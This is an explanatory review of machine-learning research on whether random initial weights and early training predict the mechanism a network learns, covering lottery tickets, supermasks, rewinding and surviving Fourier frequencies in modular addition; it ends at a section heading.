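# Whether initial weights and early training predict which mechanism a neural network will learn

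## What it takes for starting weights to explain a learned mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random when training starts. A program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called a gradient step, and training may take thousands or millions of them. The trained network does its task through some internal computation that nobody designed. The network's mechanism is that computation, described at a stated level of detail.

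Two networks with the same architecture, data and settings can learn different mechanisms because both the initialization and the data order can vary by chance. The initialization is the values of the weights before the first training step, and the data order is the sequence in which training examples reach the network. Researchers have looked for measurable features of the initialization, the data order and early training that predict which mechanism a network will learn. To examine a network at earlier stages, they use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

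Both random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. On the same software and hardware, the same seed should give the same network. Studies differ in what one seed controls. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), a single seed changes both the initialization and the batch order. Among 468 seeds for the KAN, a newer type of network, some gave very large errors, while a conventional network varied little. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), which trains networks on a physicist's model of magnetism, uses separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order, so either can be changed alone.

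Some networks also show grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97 as the hours on a clock do at 12. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on held-out examples.

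The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* credits the philosopher Wesley Salmon with distinguishing two parts of an explanation. The constitutive part covers the internal causes that make a thing work as it does, and the etiological part traces how it came about. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, has mostly given constitutive explanations. *Position* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, argues that the field neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds, and that researchers who find a circuit in one model typically do not know whether another seed would have produced it.

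### What counts as the same mechanism

Before anyone can ask why two seeds gave different mechanisms, they need a standard for "different", and the answer changes with the standard.

The strictest standard for saying that two networks learned the same mechanism is identical weights. Networks trained from different seeds almost never meet it, and the distance between their weights can be a poor guide to how much their computations differ. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust an otherwise frozen network. The weight updates from two seeds were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.026 (1 would mean the same direction), but the changes they made to the network's predictions correlated at 0.934. Each update lies in a space set by a random initial matrix that barely changes during training, so the updates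 from any two seeds would have looked unrelated, whatever they computed.

A looser standard is that the two networks have the same neurons in any order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so the fair comparison is whether each neuron in one network has a counterpart somewhere in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) surveys a related comparison for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into many simpler directions. Under one-to-one matching, sparse autoencoders from different seeds share only some of their directions. The directions that rarely find a match are concentrated in subspaces that do recur across runs, so two runs can share a subspace but divide it into different directions.

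A still looser standard counts two mechanisms as the same if they use the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks learn for adding numbers modulo some base. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the Clock algorithm adds their angles, while the Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between their positions. Networks switched sharply between the two as the researchers varied layer width and the strength of attention (the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions), which are set by the recipe rather than the seed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined both kinds of network and found that they use the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether Clock and Pizza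 networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly it is described, and both descriptions are correct.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a criterion for this level. Two networks share an interpretation if one program is a causal abstraction of both, which roughly means that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the matching change inside either network. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) goes further by recommending that explanations rest on quantities that stay the same across seeds. That is reasonable advice for describing what networks compute in general, but it leaves out the differences between seeds that a search through initial weights is meant to explain.

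The loosest standard for saying that two networks learned the same mechanism is that they behave the same way. This should include behaviour on new inputs, because success on familiar ones is weak evidence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They were trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with the activity that a different input produces, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the network give the other input's answer more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and training can move a network across it without changing its accuracy.

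An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs of a kind absent from training, can reveal differences between networks that an ordinary test misses. But a difference in scores may be noise. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan (2023) in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. There is no point in looking for the cause of such a difference in the initial weights, since the runs don't differ in any lasting way. For certified robustness (a proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the output), the corresponding correlations were 96.3% and 45.5%, so the seed does seem to have a lasting effect there, though its strength varies with the dataset.

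The level of description also determines how much there is to predict. If the outcome is the exact weights, every run has a different outcome, so no run helps predict the next. A description can also be so coarse that all runs have the same outcome. Then there are no differences between seeds to predict, only the question of why the recipe always leads to that outcome (philosophers call the answer an equilibrium explanation). A search for predictors needs a level in between, with a few outcomes that each occur in many runs.

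### Why the seed is a cause that informs nobody

The seed is a cause of the mechanism under James Woodward's interventionist account, a standard account of causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E only through C. Replacing seed 7 with seed 8 is a nearly ideal intervention, and it changes the final network.

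Woodward asks more of an explanation, though. It should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, using a generalization that gives the effect for other values of the cause. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a straight wire partly because the same law gives the field around a bent one. No comparable generalization lets us work out which mechanism a network will learn from seed 8 given what it learned from seed 7.

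Woodward's idea of causal specificity gets closer to what is missing. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About*, explains it with Woodward's example of a radio. The on/off switch affects whether a station comes through but has little influence on which one. The tuning dial gives fine control over the station because its many positions correspond to many stations. More formally, the ideal is a one-to-one mapping between states of the cause and states of the effect. A cause is specific to the degree that each of its states leads to one state of the effect, few of its states lead to the same one, and most states of the effect can be reached from some state of the cause.

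Awkwardly, the seed fits this definition rather well. If the effect is the final weights, and we count only weights that some seed can produce, then each seed reliably gives one result and different seeds almost never give the same one. But unlike the positions of a radio dial, seeds have no meaningful order. A small turn of the dial moves the radio to a nearby frequency, and David Lewis's older notion of influence, on which Woodward drew, refers explicitly to "not too distant" alterations of the cause. Seeds 7 and 8 are adjacent numbers, but designers of random number generators try to make their streams unrelated. The seed is like a dial whose positions have been shuffled, so knowing what plays at position 7 doesn't help predict what plays at position 8.

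An invented example shows how much this costs. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks, from seeds 1 to 100, and finds mechanism X in 60 of them and mechanism Y in 40. The base rate of X, meaning how often it occurs across runs, is 60%. Information theory measures the uncertainty about a single run in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

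Paul Griffiths and colleagues, whose proposal Ferreira Ruiz also reviews, measure specificity as the drop in this uncertainty once an intervention has set the cause. The researcher could make a lookup table that lists the mechanism learned from each of the 100 seeds. For those seeds, the table would remove all 0.97 bits of uncertainty, the highest score possible. But it would have no row for seed 101, so the best guess would still be X, which is right 60% of the time. Training network 101 would reveal its mechanism, but would only add another row to the table.

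A feature of the initial weights is different because researchers can also measure it for seed 101 before training starts. To help explain which mechanism appears, the feature must predict the mechanism with more than 60% accuracy on seeds that weren't used to find the feature. A predictor is a quantity that researchers measure at initialization or early in training and then use to predict the mechanism in new runs.

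### Four tests of a proposed feature

The weakest evidence is a correlation across seeds, in which the feature tends to be high in runs that end with X and low in runs that end with Y. There is no limit to the number of features one could compute from a network's weights, and of 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome, about 50 will pass a 5% significance test by chance. A correlation found after a wide search is therefore little more than a reason to run the next test.

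That next test is prediction on unseen seeds. The researcher fixes the rule on the first 100 runs, say "a high value means X and a low value means Y", and then trains 100 more. Suppose 60 of the new runs give X again. The feature is high in 55 runs, 45 of which end with X, and low in the other 45, 30 of which end with Y. The rule is right 75 times, while always guessing X would be right 60 times. Chance alone moves a count like this by about 5 either way, so 75 is convincing, but 65 would not have been. The gain looks more modest in bits, because the feature removes about 0.18 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Most of what decides between X and Y is therefore not captured by this feature.

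Accuracy is a poor measure of a predictor when one outcome is rare. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) report that only 5.4% of their 278 seeds gave good runs, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right more than 94% of the time and would never find a good run. A better test is to compare the number of good runs among those the predictor ranks highest with the number in a random sample of the same size.

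Crossing initializations with data orders is a stronger test still. An experiment could train all 100 combinations of ten initializations and ten data orders, as Yang and Park did on a selection of their runs. If the initialization decides the mechanism, each initialization gives the same result under every data order. If the data order decides, each data order gives the same result for every initialization. If neither pattern holds, and each initialization gives X under some data orders and Y under others with no overall tendency, then only the combination decides. The grid also limits how accurately the initial weights can predict the mechanism. If every initialization gives X under six of the ten data orders and Y under the other four, no feature of the initial weights can predict the result with more than 60% accuracy, because the result varies only with the data order.

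Crossing initialization seeds with data-order seeds matters most for features that researchers measure after training has begun. The weights at step 500, for example, depend on both the initial weights and the data order, so a successful prediction from them doesn't show which was responsible.

Editing the feature comes closest to Woodward's definition of a cause. The researcher takes an initialization that would have led to Y, changes only the feature, setting it to the value typical of X, and trains the network. If the feature influences the outcome, more of the edited runs should end with X, and the reverse edit should produce more Y. Changing only the feature is hard. For example, enlarging one group of weights also enlarges the network's weights overall, which may have its own effect, so the experiment needs a control edit of equal size that leaves the feature unchanged. A feature that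 predicts well can still fail this test if it is only correlated with the real cause.

A feature can also pass the editing test but fail the prediction test, so both are needed. The typical size of the initial weights is a cause of what a network learns, since setting them all to zero would ruin training in most architectures. But every seed of one recipe shares that setting, so it cannot explain why seed 7 gave X and seed 8 gave Y. That explanation requires what Kenneth Waters, another philosopher of biology whom Ferreira Ruiz discusses, calls an actual difference maker, which is a cause that made the difference within a given population. Here the population is the set of runs from one recipe. A good explanation names a feature that varies across those runs, predicts the outcome in new ones, and changes the outcome when edited.

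### Which mechanism, and when

A feature may also predict when a network learns without predicting what it learns. Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects and varied the share of all possible examples used for training, a setting of the recipe. When that share was around 25–30%, each cut of one percentage point raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. Final accuracy stayed at 100% across a range of training-set sizes, so within that range the share affected when the network generalized but not whether it did.

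A fixed limit on training steps can make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in mechanism. Most of the runs in *Grokking* were limited to 100,000 steps. The division network described earlier showed very little sign of generalizing before that point, so an observer who stopped there would have classified it as memorizing. Its limit was a million steps, and it generalized. If some feature of the initial weights only doubled or halved the speed of learning, a study with a fixed limit would find that it separated the runs into "memorizers" and "generalizers", and the feature would look like a predictor of mechanism.

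The available evidence sometimes cannot settle whether a network is slow to generalize or will never do so. For example, Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and none generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the examples to train on. A high validation score also doesn't identify the mechanism, since a Clock network and a Pizza network can both add correctly. To predict which mechanism appears, researchers therefore have to train networks long enough for the slow ones to generalize, then look inside them or test them on inputs that distinguish the candidate mechanisms.

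## Lottery tickets in image classifiers

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights, usually by setting them to zero after training. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy, but if the remaining sparse network is retrained from new random weights, it usually ends up less accurate than the original. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that the sparse network trained well if each remaining weight started from the same value as in the original run.

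The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense (unpruned) network with random initial weights contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. Let θ₀ be the initial weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask that keeps only a small share of the weights gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a.

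The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that some connections happen to start with values that suit the task. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training of a dense network works by finding and training a well-initialized subset of connections. If so, a researcher who could identify that subset before training would know a good deal about what the network would learn.

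### Finding a ticket by repeated pruning

Their search procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

Each round keeps about 80% of the weights left by the previous one, so about 21% remain after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Every round requires a complete training run. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation, but *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes this method as the primary way to find tickets.

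Frankle and Carbin started with LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. A subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. As pruning went on, test accuracy rose by a little over 0.3 percentage points, and it fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where they used three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. These subnetworks learned up to 3.5 times faster, gained up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and stayed more accurate than the full networks until only about 2% of the weights were left.

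Frankle and Carbin tested the role of the initial weights by keeping each ticket's mask but drawing fresh random weights from the same distribution, three times per ticket. On LeNet, the networks with fresh weights fell below the original accuracy when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the same mask with fresh weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask also had some value without the original weights, since moderate pruning with fresh weights maintained or improved accuracy in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

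Replacing the ticket's initial weights is an intervention, so the evidence goes beyond correlation. But the experiment replaces every kept weight at once, so it doesn't show what made the old values useful. Frankle and Carbin ruled out one simple explanation, that the ticket's weights start close to their final values, because those weights move further during training than other weights do.

The control may also be unfair, because a mask is a list of positions and a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary. With fresh weights, the neuron best suited to a given role may be elsewhere in the layer, where the old mask has cut the connections it needs. A fairer comparison would first reorder the mask to fit the new initialization, as Adnan and colleagues did in 2025.

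### The sign of a starting weight

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested what the original starting values contribute. Using LeNet and the same three convolutional networks, they kept the masks but replaced the starting weights. They either drew new values, shuffled the kept values within each layer, or gave every weight in a layer the same size with a random sign. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket. All three improved when the experiment was repeated with each weight given its original sign, and the version with a single size per layer did about as well as the ticket with its exact starting values.

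The shuffled version also controls for a possible confound, the size of the initial weights. Weights that end up large tend to have started large, so a mask that keeps the largest final weights also tends to select large initial ones. Drawing new random weights loses this bias toward large values. Shuffling the kept weights preserves their sizes, but the network still does worse than with the original arrangement unless each connection keeps its original sign.

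Given the mask, most of what matters about a starting weight is its sign. Initial signs are random, with about half of them positive, and a positive sign helps only if the trained network turns out to require a positive weight at that position. The useful feature is therefore agreement between the initial signs and the eventual solution, and that solution doesn't exist yet when training begins.

In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue that the correct weight signs are enough to make a sparse network trainable from scratch, but that existing methods for pruning at initialization don't find them. Their method, Sign-In, keeps the mask fixed and makes it easier for training to correct the signs. It expresses each weight through other adjustable numbers, which changes the path that training takes and provably produces sign flips. They report that this improves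 sparse training from scratch, but that it still falls short of methods that train a dense network first and prune it afterwards.

### Choosing a mask is a form of training

Zhou and colleagues froze pruned weights at their initial values instead of setting them to zero, and the networks did significantly worse except at high levels of pruning. They suggested that most of the pruned weights had already been moving towards zero during training, so zeroing them completed what training had begun. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had shrunk during training and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This matched the original tickets at low pruning rates and beat them at high ones. Zeroing only the pruned weights that had grown did worse than freezing all the pruned weights at their initial values.

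If masking moves weights in the direction of training, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues found that some masks do, and called them supermasks. A randomly initialized network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. Applying a ticket's mask to the initial weights, without training them, raised this to nearly 40%. Another mask, which kept only weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the initial weights with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to as much as 86% and 41%.

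They then optimized the mask directly while keeping the weights frozen at their random values. Their largest convolutional network reached 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, close to the 78.3% it achieved with ordinary training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, developed a stronger search method called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, say the top 30%. Gradient steps adjust the scores but never the weights. They also adjust the scores of unused weights, so a discarded weight can return. In a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, the method found a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights that reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A smaller network, ResNet-34, gets the same accuracy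 with 21.8 million trained weights, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 gets 78.1%. Accuracy was highest when the starting weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign. With starting weights drawn from a bell curve, it was 67.95%.

The selection can also work without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave each connection a fixed set of random values and trained scores to choose one of them. With eight values per connection, a six-layer convolutional network reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the same network with ordinary training. The larger VGG-19 reached 91%, against 92.6% with ordinary training.

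It is tempting to conclude that the solution was already hidden in the initial weights. In a sense it was, but Ramanujan and colleagues' own explanation shows why this says little about any particular seed. Let q be the tiny probability that one subnetwork of a random network performs well, and S the number of subnetworks. If the subnetworks were independent, the probability that none of them performs well would be:

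(1 − q)^S

The number of subnetworks, S, grows so quickly with the width of the network that the probability of having no good subnetwork soon becomes negligible. Subnetworks overlap, so the formula is only a guide to intuition, but it applies equally to every seed. If nearly all initializations of a wide network contain a good subnetwork, its presence cannot explain why one seed led to mechanism X and another to mechanism Y.

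Most of the information about the task comes from the choice of mask. Choosing which 30% of the weights to keep takes up to 0.88 bits per weight, or about 61 million bits for the Wide ResNet-50. The search uses the labelled training images to make this choice, whereas ordinary training uses them to set the values of the weights. With so many possible masks, it isn't surprising that random weights are enough.

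### Why larger networks need a later starting point

The original procedure was less reliable on deeper networks. When Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at its usual learning rate (the size of each gradient step), pruning found no winning tickets, and the original starting values were no better than fresh ones. A learning rate ten times lower restored the advantage over fresh weights but somewhat reduced accuracy. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, also restored the advantage. With 10,000 steps of warmup, they found winning tickets that kept as little as 1.5% of the weights.

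Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the problem across a wider range of image classifiers. For each one they picked an extreme level of pruning and reset the surviving weights to step zero. They compared the result with a random mask of the same sparsity and with the ticket's mask filled with fresh weights. Some of their test accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

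| Network | Full network | Ticket from step zero | Random mask | Same mask, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate (CIFAR-10) | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| VGG-16, warmup (CIFAR-10) | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-20, standard (CIFAR-10) | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| VGG-16, standard (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
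| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 |

In the first three rows, the ticket matches the full network and both controls do worse. In the last three, the ticket also does worse than the full network. On the standard ResNet-20, neither the ticket's mask nor its starting weights gave any advantage. On the standard VGG-16, the ticket's mask was about 1.5 points better than a random one, but fresh weights did as well as the original ones with that mask.

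Frankle and colleagues solved this problem by rewinding. They trained the dense network briefly, saved its weights, and later reset the weights that survived pruning to those saved values instead of the initial ones. ResNet-20 needed about 500 steps of training before the save, or 0.8% of its total. VGG-16 needed about 1,000 steps, ResNet-50 about five passes through the data, and Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, about six. When rewound to those points or later, the pruned networks reached full accuracy even at these extreme levels of pruning. Networks with random masks or fresh weights did not reach full accuracy at any rewinding point they tried.

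A few hundred steps make such a difference because of the data order. Frankle and colleagues found that these very sparse subnetworks reach full accuracy only when retraining them on differently ordered data leads to essentially the same solution, which they test by interpolating linearly between the trained networks' weights. LeNet's tickets have this property from step zero, while those of the standard ResNet-20 and VGG-16 acquire it early in training, after some of the data has changed the weights.

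For these larger networks, the initial weights and the mask are not enough to recover the result. The weights at step 500 are, but they reflect 500 batches of data as well as the initialization. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound networks "winning tickets", since the term refers to a lucky initialization and rewound weights have already been partly trained. At these extreme levels of pruning, VGG-16 has winning tickets at step zero with warmup or a low learning rate but none with its standard settings, so the architecture alone doesn't fix how much an initialization determines. Smaller early steps presumably keep the network closer to its starting point, so the initial values have a more lasting influence.

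### When random tickets do as well

Before the work on rewinding, Liu and colleagues (2019) challenged the hypothesis by reporting that pruned networks can train well from fresh random weights. On VGG-19, they removed up to 80% of the weights, reinitialized the rest, and still matched the original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin replied that they saw the same result at that level of pruning, but not at higher levels. With warmup, their tickets still worked with 98.5% of the weights removed, whereas fresh weights gave much lower accuracy.

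Frankle and colleagues' later measurements support this reply but limit the original claim. On VGG-16, random masks did as well as the full network as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only masks from iterative magnitude pruning matched it, and only with suitable rewinding, while below 1.2% nothing did. The corresponding limits for ResNet-20, which has far fewer weights to spare, were 80% and 13.4%. A study that prunes half the weights of a large network and finds no advantage for the ticket is therefore testing it where it has little room to improve on a random mask.

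A ticket's advantage may come from something coarser than its individual connections, such as how many weights it keeps in each layer. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with two controls. One shuffled the mask within each layer, which preserved the number of connections per layer but not their arrangement. The other kept the mask and drew new weights. The original tickets were the most accurate in every configuration. But both controls came close in two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, which suggests that the number of weights kept in each layer accounts for much of the tickets' success in those networks. The original tickets had the largest advantage in ViT-tiny, a small image transformer.

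The scale of the starting weights can also distort comparisons with sparse networks trained from scratch. Standard recipes set this scale by the number of connections into each neuron, which pruning reduces unevenly. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) trained a version of LeNet with 95% of its weights removed. With the scale meant for a dense network, accuracy averaged 63% and varied widely between runs. When they adjusted the scale to the connections each neuron had, average accuracy rose to 97.7%, close to the lottery ticket's 98.3%. For this network, most of the apparent disadvantage of starting from scratch came from a badly chosen scale. The correction had no effect on the final accuracy of ResNet-50, where sparse training from scratch stayed near 70.6% and a rewound ticket reached 75.75%.

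The effect is real but narrower after these controls. At high sparsity, in small networks or with suitable recipes, a ticket trained from its original starting weights is more accurate than the same ticket trained from fresh ones.

### Tickets can only be identified in hindsight

These results don't yet make a winning ticket a predictor, because its mask comes from the weights at the end of training, usually after ten or more complete runs. A researcher has to train seed 101 to find its ticket, and by then the network that the ticket was supposed to predict already exists. The ticket for seed 100 doesn't help, since its mask won't fit seed 101's weights.

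The objection would no longer hold if the mask could be chosen from something measurable at the start. The obvious candidate is the size of the initial weights. Zhou and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing a mask, including one that keeps the largest initial weights and another that keeps weights at random. The rules that matched the full network all use the final weights, since they keep weights that ended up large, had grown in size, or had moved far in either direction. Weights at the rewinding point also appear to be a poor substitute for the final ones. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which researchers pruned the smallest weights at that point, and the networks ended with higher error than those with a mask from the end of training.

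Gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, is a more sophisticated candidate predictor. It approximates how much the next step will reduce the loss. GraSP, a method for pruning at initialization, chooses its mask to preserve gradient flow, and its inventors reported that higher flow at the start was associated with better final accuracy. But Evci and colleagues found that lottery tickets succeed even though they start with gradient flow about as poor as that of ordinary sparse networks. They also cite evidence that methods like GraSP gain more from how they distribute sparsity across layers than from which connections they select.

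Evci and colleagues argue that tickets succeed by relearning an existing solution and don't discover new ones. They report that a ticket's starting weights lie in the same basin of attraction (a region from which training leads to the same solution) as the pruned network from which its mask came. The retrained ticket also makes very similar predictions to that network. This makes the ticket's success much less mysterious, because a researcher who starts from the same weights and removes the connections that turned out to be unnecessary reaches roughly the same solution. The original weights matter in such an experiment because they lead to that particular solution. Fresh weights might lead just as readily to a different good solution, which would need a different mask.

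Paul and colleagues describe geometrically what the mask contributes. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Deleting weights confines the network to a flat slice of that space, and at high sparsity most slices contain no good solution. Using ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found that each successful round of pruning picks out a slice that still passes through the region of good solutions around the current network. Retraining from the rewound weights then leads back into that region. When pruning went far enough that accuracy broke down, the retrained network no longer ended up in the same region as the previous one.

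They also found that this return tolerates sizeable changes to the starting point. When rewinding was late enough to work, any two starting points as far apart as those of consecutive pruning rounds trained to the same region. The precise values of the rewound weights therefore matter less than one might expect from the lottery metaphor. However, small changes can accumulate over many rounds. On ImageNet, the networks from neighbouring rounds shared a region, but those from the earliest and the last successful round did not. The final ticket can therefore differ from the original network in more than its size.

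### From accuracy to mechanism

Nearly all of these studies measure accuracy, and sometimes the speed of learning, so they don't identify which mechanism a network learned. Evci and colleagues come closer by comparing networks' predictions, but two networks can agree on nearly every test image while using different mechanisms. The experiments also compare a network with altered versions of itself, rather than comparing the initial weights of many networks that were trained from different seeds and learned different mechanisms.

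*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examines the mechanism inside a lottery ticket, though on an artificial task with no images. The network learns a logical rule made up of clauses, such as one involving inputs 2, 5, 7 and 12. Its mechanism can be read from its weights because individual neurons represent clauses through characteristic patterns of positive and negative weights, which the paper calls codes. In the run the paper describes in detail, the starting weights contain far fewer codes than the trained network does. The mask keeps the 25% of weights that were largest after training. Applying it to the starting weights, with no further training, increases the number of codes and raises accuracy to 85.6%. Training the sparse network then adds many more codes and raises accuracy to 96.3%.

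So part of this mechanism was present in the starting weights, obscured by the other 75% of them, and training had to build the rest. Many of the positions that the mask kept started far from their final codes. The mask also came from the finished network, so nobody could have used it before training to tell the useful fragments from the other patterns in random weights.

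## Which Fourier frequencies survive in modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition build their solution from waves of a few frequencies, and their random starting weights already contain every possible frequency at some strength. There are far fewer possible frequencies than subnetworks in an image classifier, so a researcher can measure them all before training and see which remain afterward.

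### Adding by rotating around circles

The task is to add two numbers modulo p, where p is usually prime. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11.

To find the waves, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosines. Suppose a neuron has one weight w[n] for each number n from 0 to p − 1. If p is odd, the list equals a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves:

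w[n] = c + Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkn/p + φₖ), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2

Here k is the Fourier frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes as n runs through all p numbers. The magnitude Aₖ is the height of the wave, and the phase φₖ shifts it sideways. The transform rewrites the weights without losing any information. Random weights contain all the frequencies, but after training a few frequencies often make up nearly all of the weights.

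Two waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, place the numbers around a circle, with n at the angle 2πkn/p. At frequency 1 the numbers sit in their usual order. At frequency 2 with p = 59, the neighbours of 0 are 29 and 30. To add a and b, the network adds their angles, and a sum that passes a full turn wraps around, as modular addition requires. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

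score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 at the correct answer and less than 1 elsewhere. This is the Clock algorithm.

One circle would be enough in principle, but a few with well-spread frequencies separate the correct answer much more clearly. With p = 59 and only frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.994. On an added circle of frequency 20, those two numbers are more than a third of the way around from the correct answer and score −0.53. With both circles, the closest competitors are three away from the correct answer, and the margin over them is about 0.06, ten times what it was.

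### Which circles survive training

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 59, which has 29 frequencies, to find out what determines which ones survive. Each number has an embedding, a list of 128 trainable weights. The network joins the embeddings of a and b and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. All weights start as random draws from a bell curve. Training uses 80% of possible pairs and runs for 30,000 steps with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

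Ding and colleagues define a frequency's signal as its squared magnitude, summed over the 128 dimensions of the embedding. After training, three to five frequencies have a large signal, and the signals of the others have decayed almost to zero. They call the first group surviving and the second dead, and compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources. A trained network could not add with only one of its circles left. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

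The number of frequencies that survive depends largely on the model and training settings. It rose with the size of the embedding and with the modulus, and it fell gradually as the researchers raised weight decay from zero. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize. Which frequencies survive varies from run to run. There are 23,751 possible sets of four, far too many to compare as separate outcomes, so Ding and colleagues examined how likely each frequency was to survive.

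They drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new hidden-layer weights and new training data every time. A frequency's survival rate is the share of those 50 runs in which it survived. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the frequency's initial signal. With 128 independent dimensions, the initial signal should vary by only about 9% around its average from one frequency to the next, so modest differences in the starting embedding seem to have a visible effect on which frequencies survive.

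The correlation is less informative about any single run, because it uses rates, and averaging over 50 runs removes most of the run-to-run variation. Ding and colleagues report that frequencies with a large initial signal did not always survive. When the outcome changed but the embedding stayed the same, the difference could have come from the starting weights of the hidden layers or the choice of training data, since both changed together.

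Another plausible predictor is how closely the initial embedding resembles a circle at each frequency. The researchers measured this, but the evidence that a closer resemblance made a frequency more likely to survive was inconclusive.

### Editing the starting embedding

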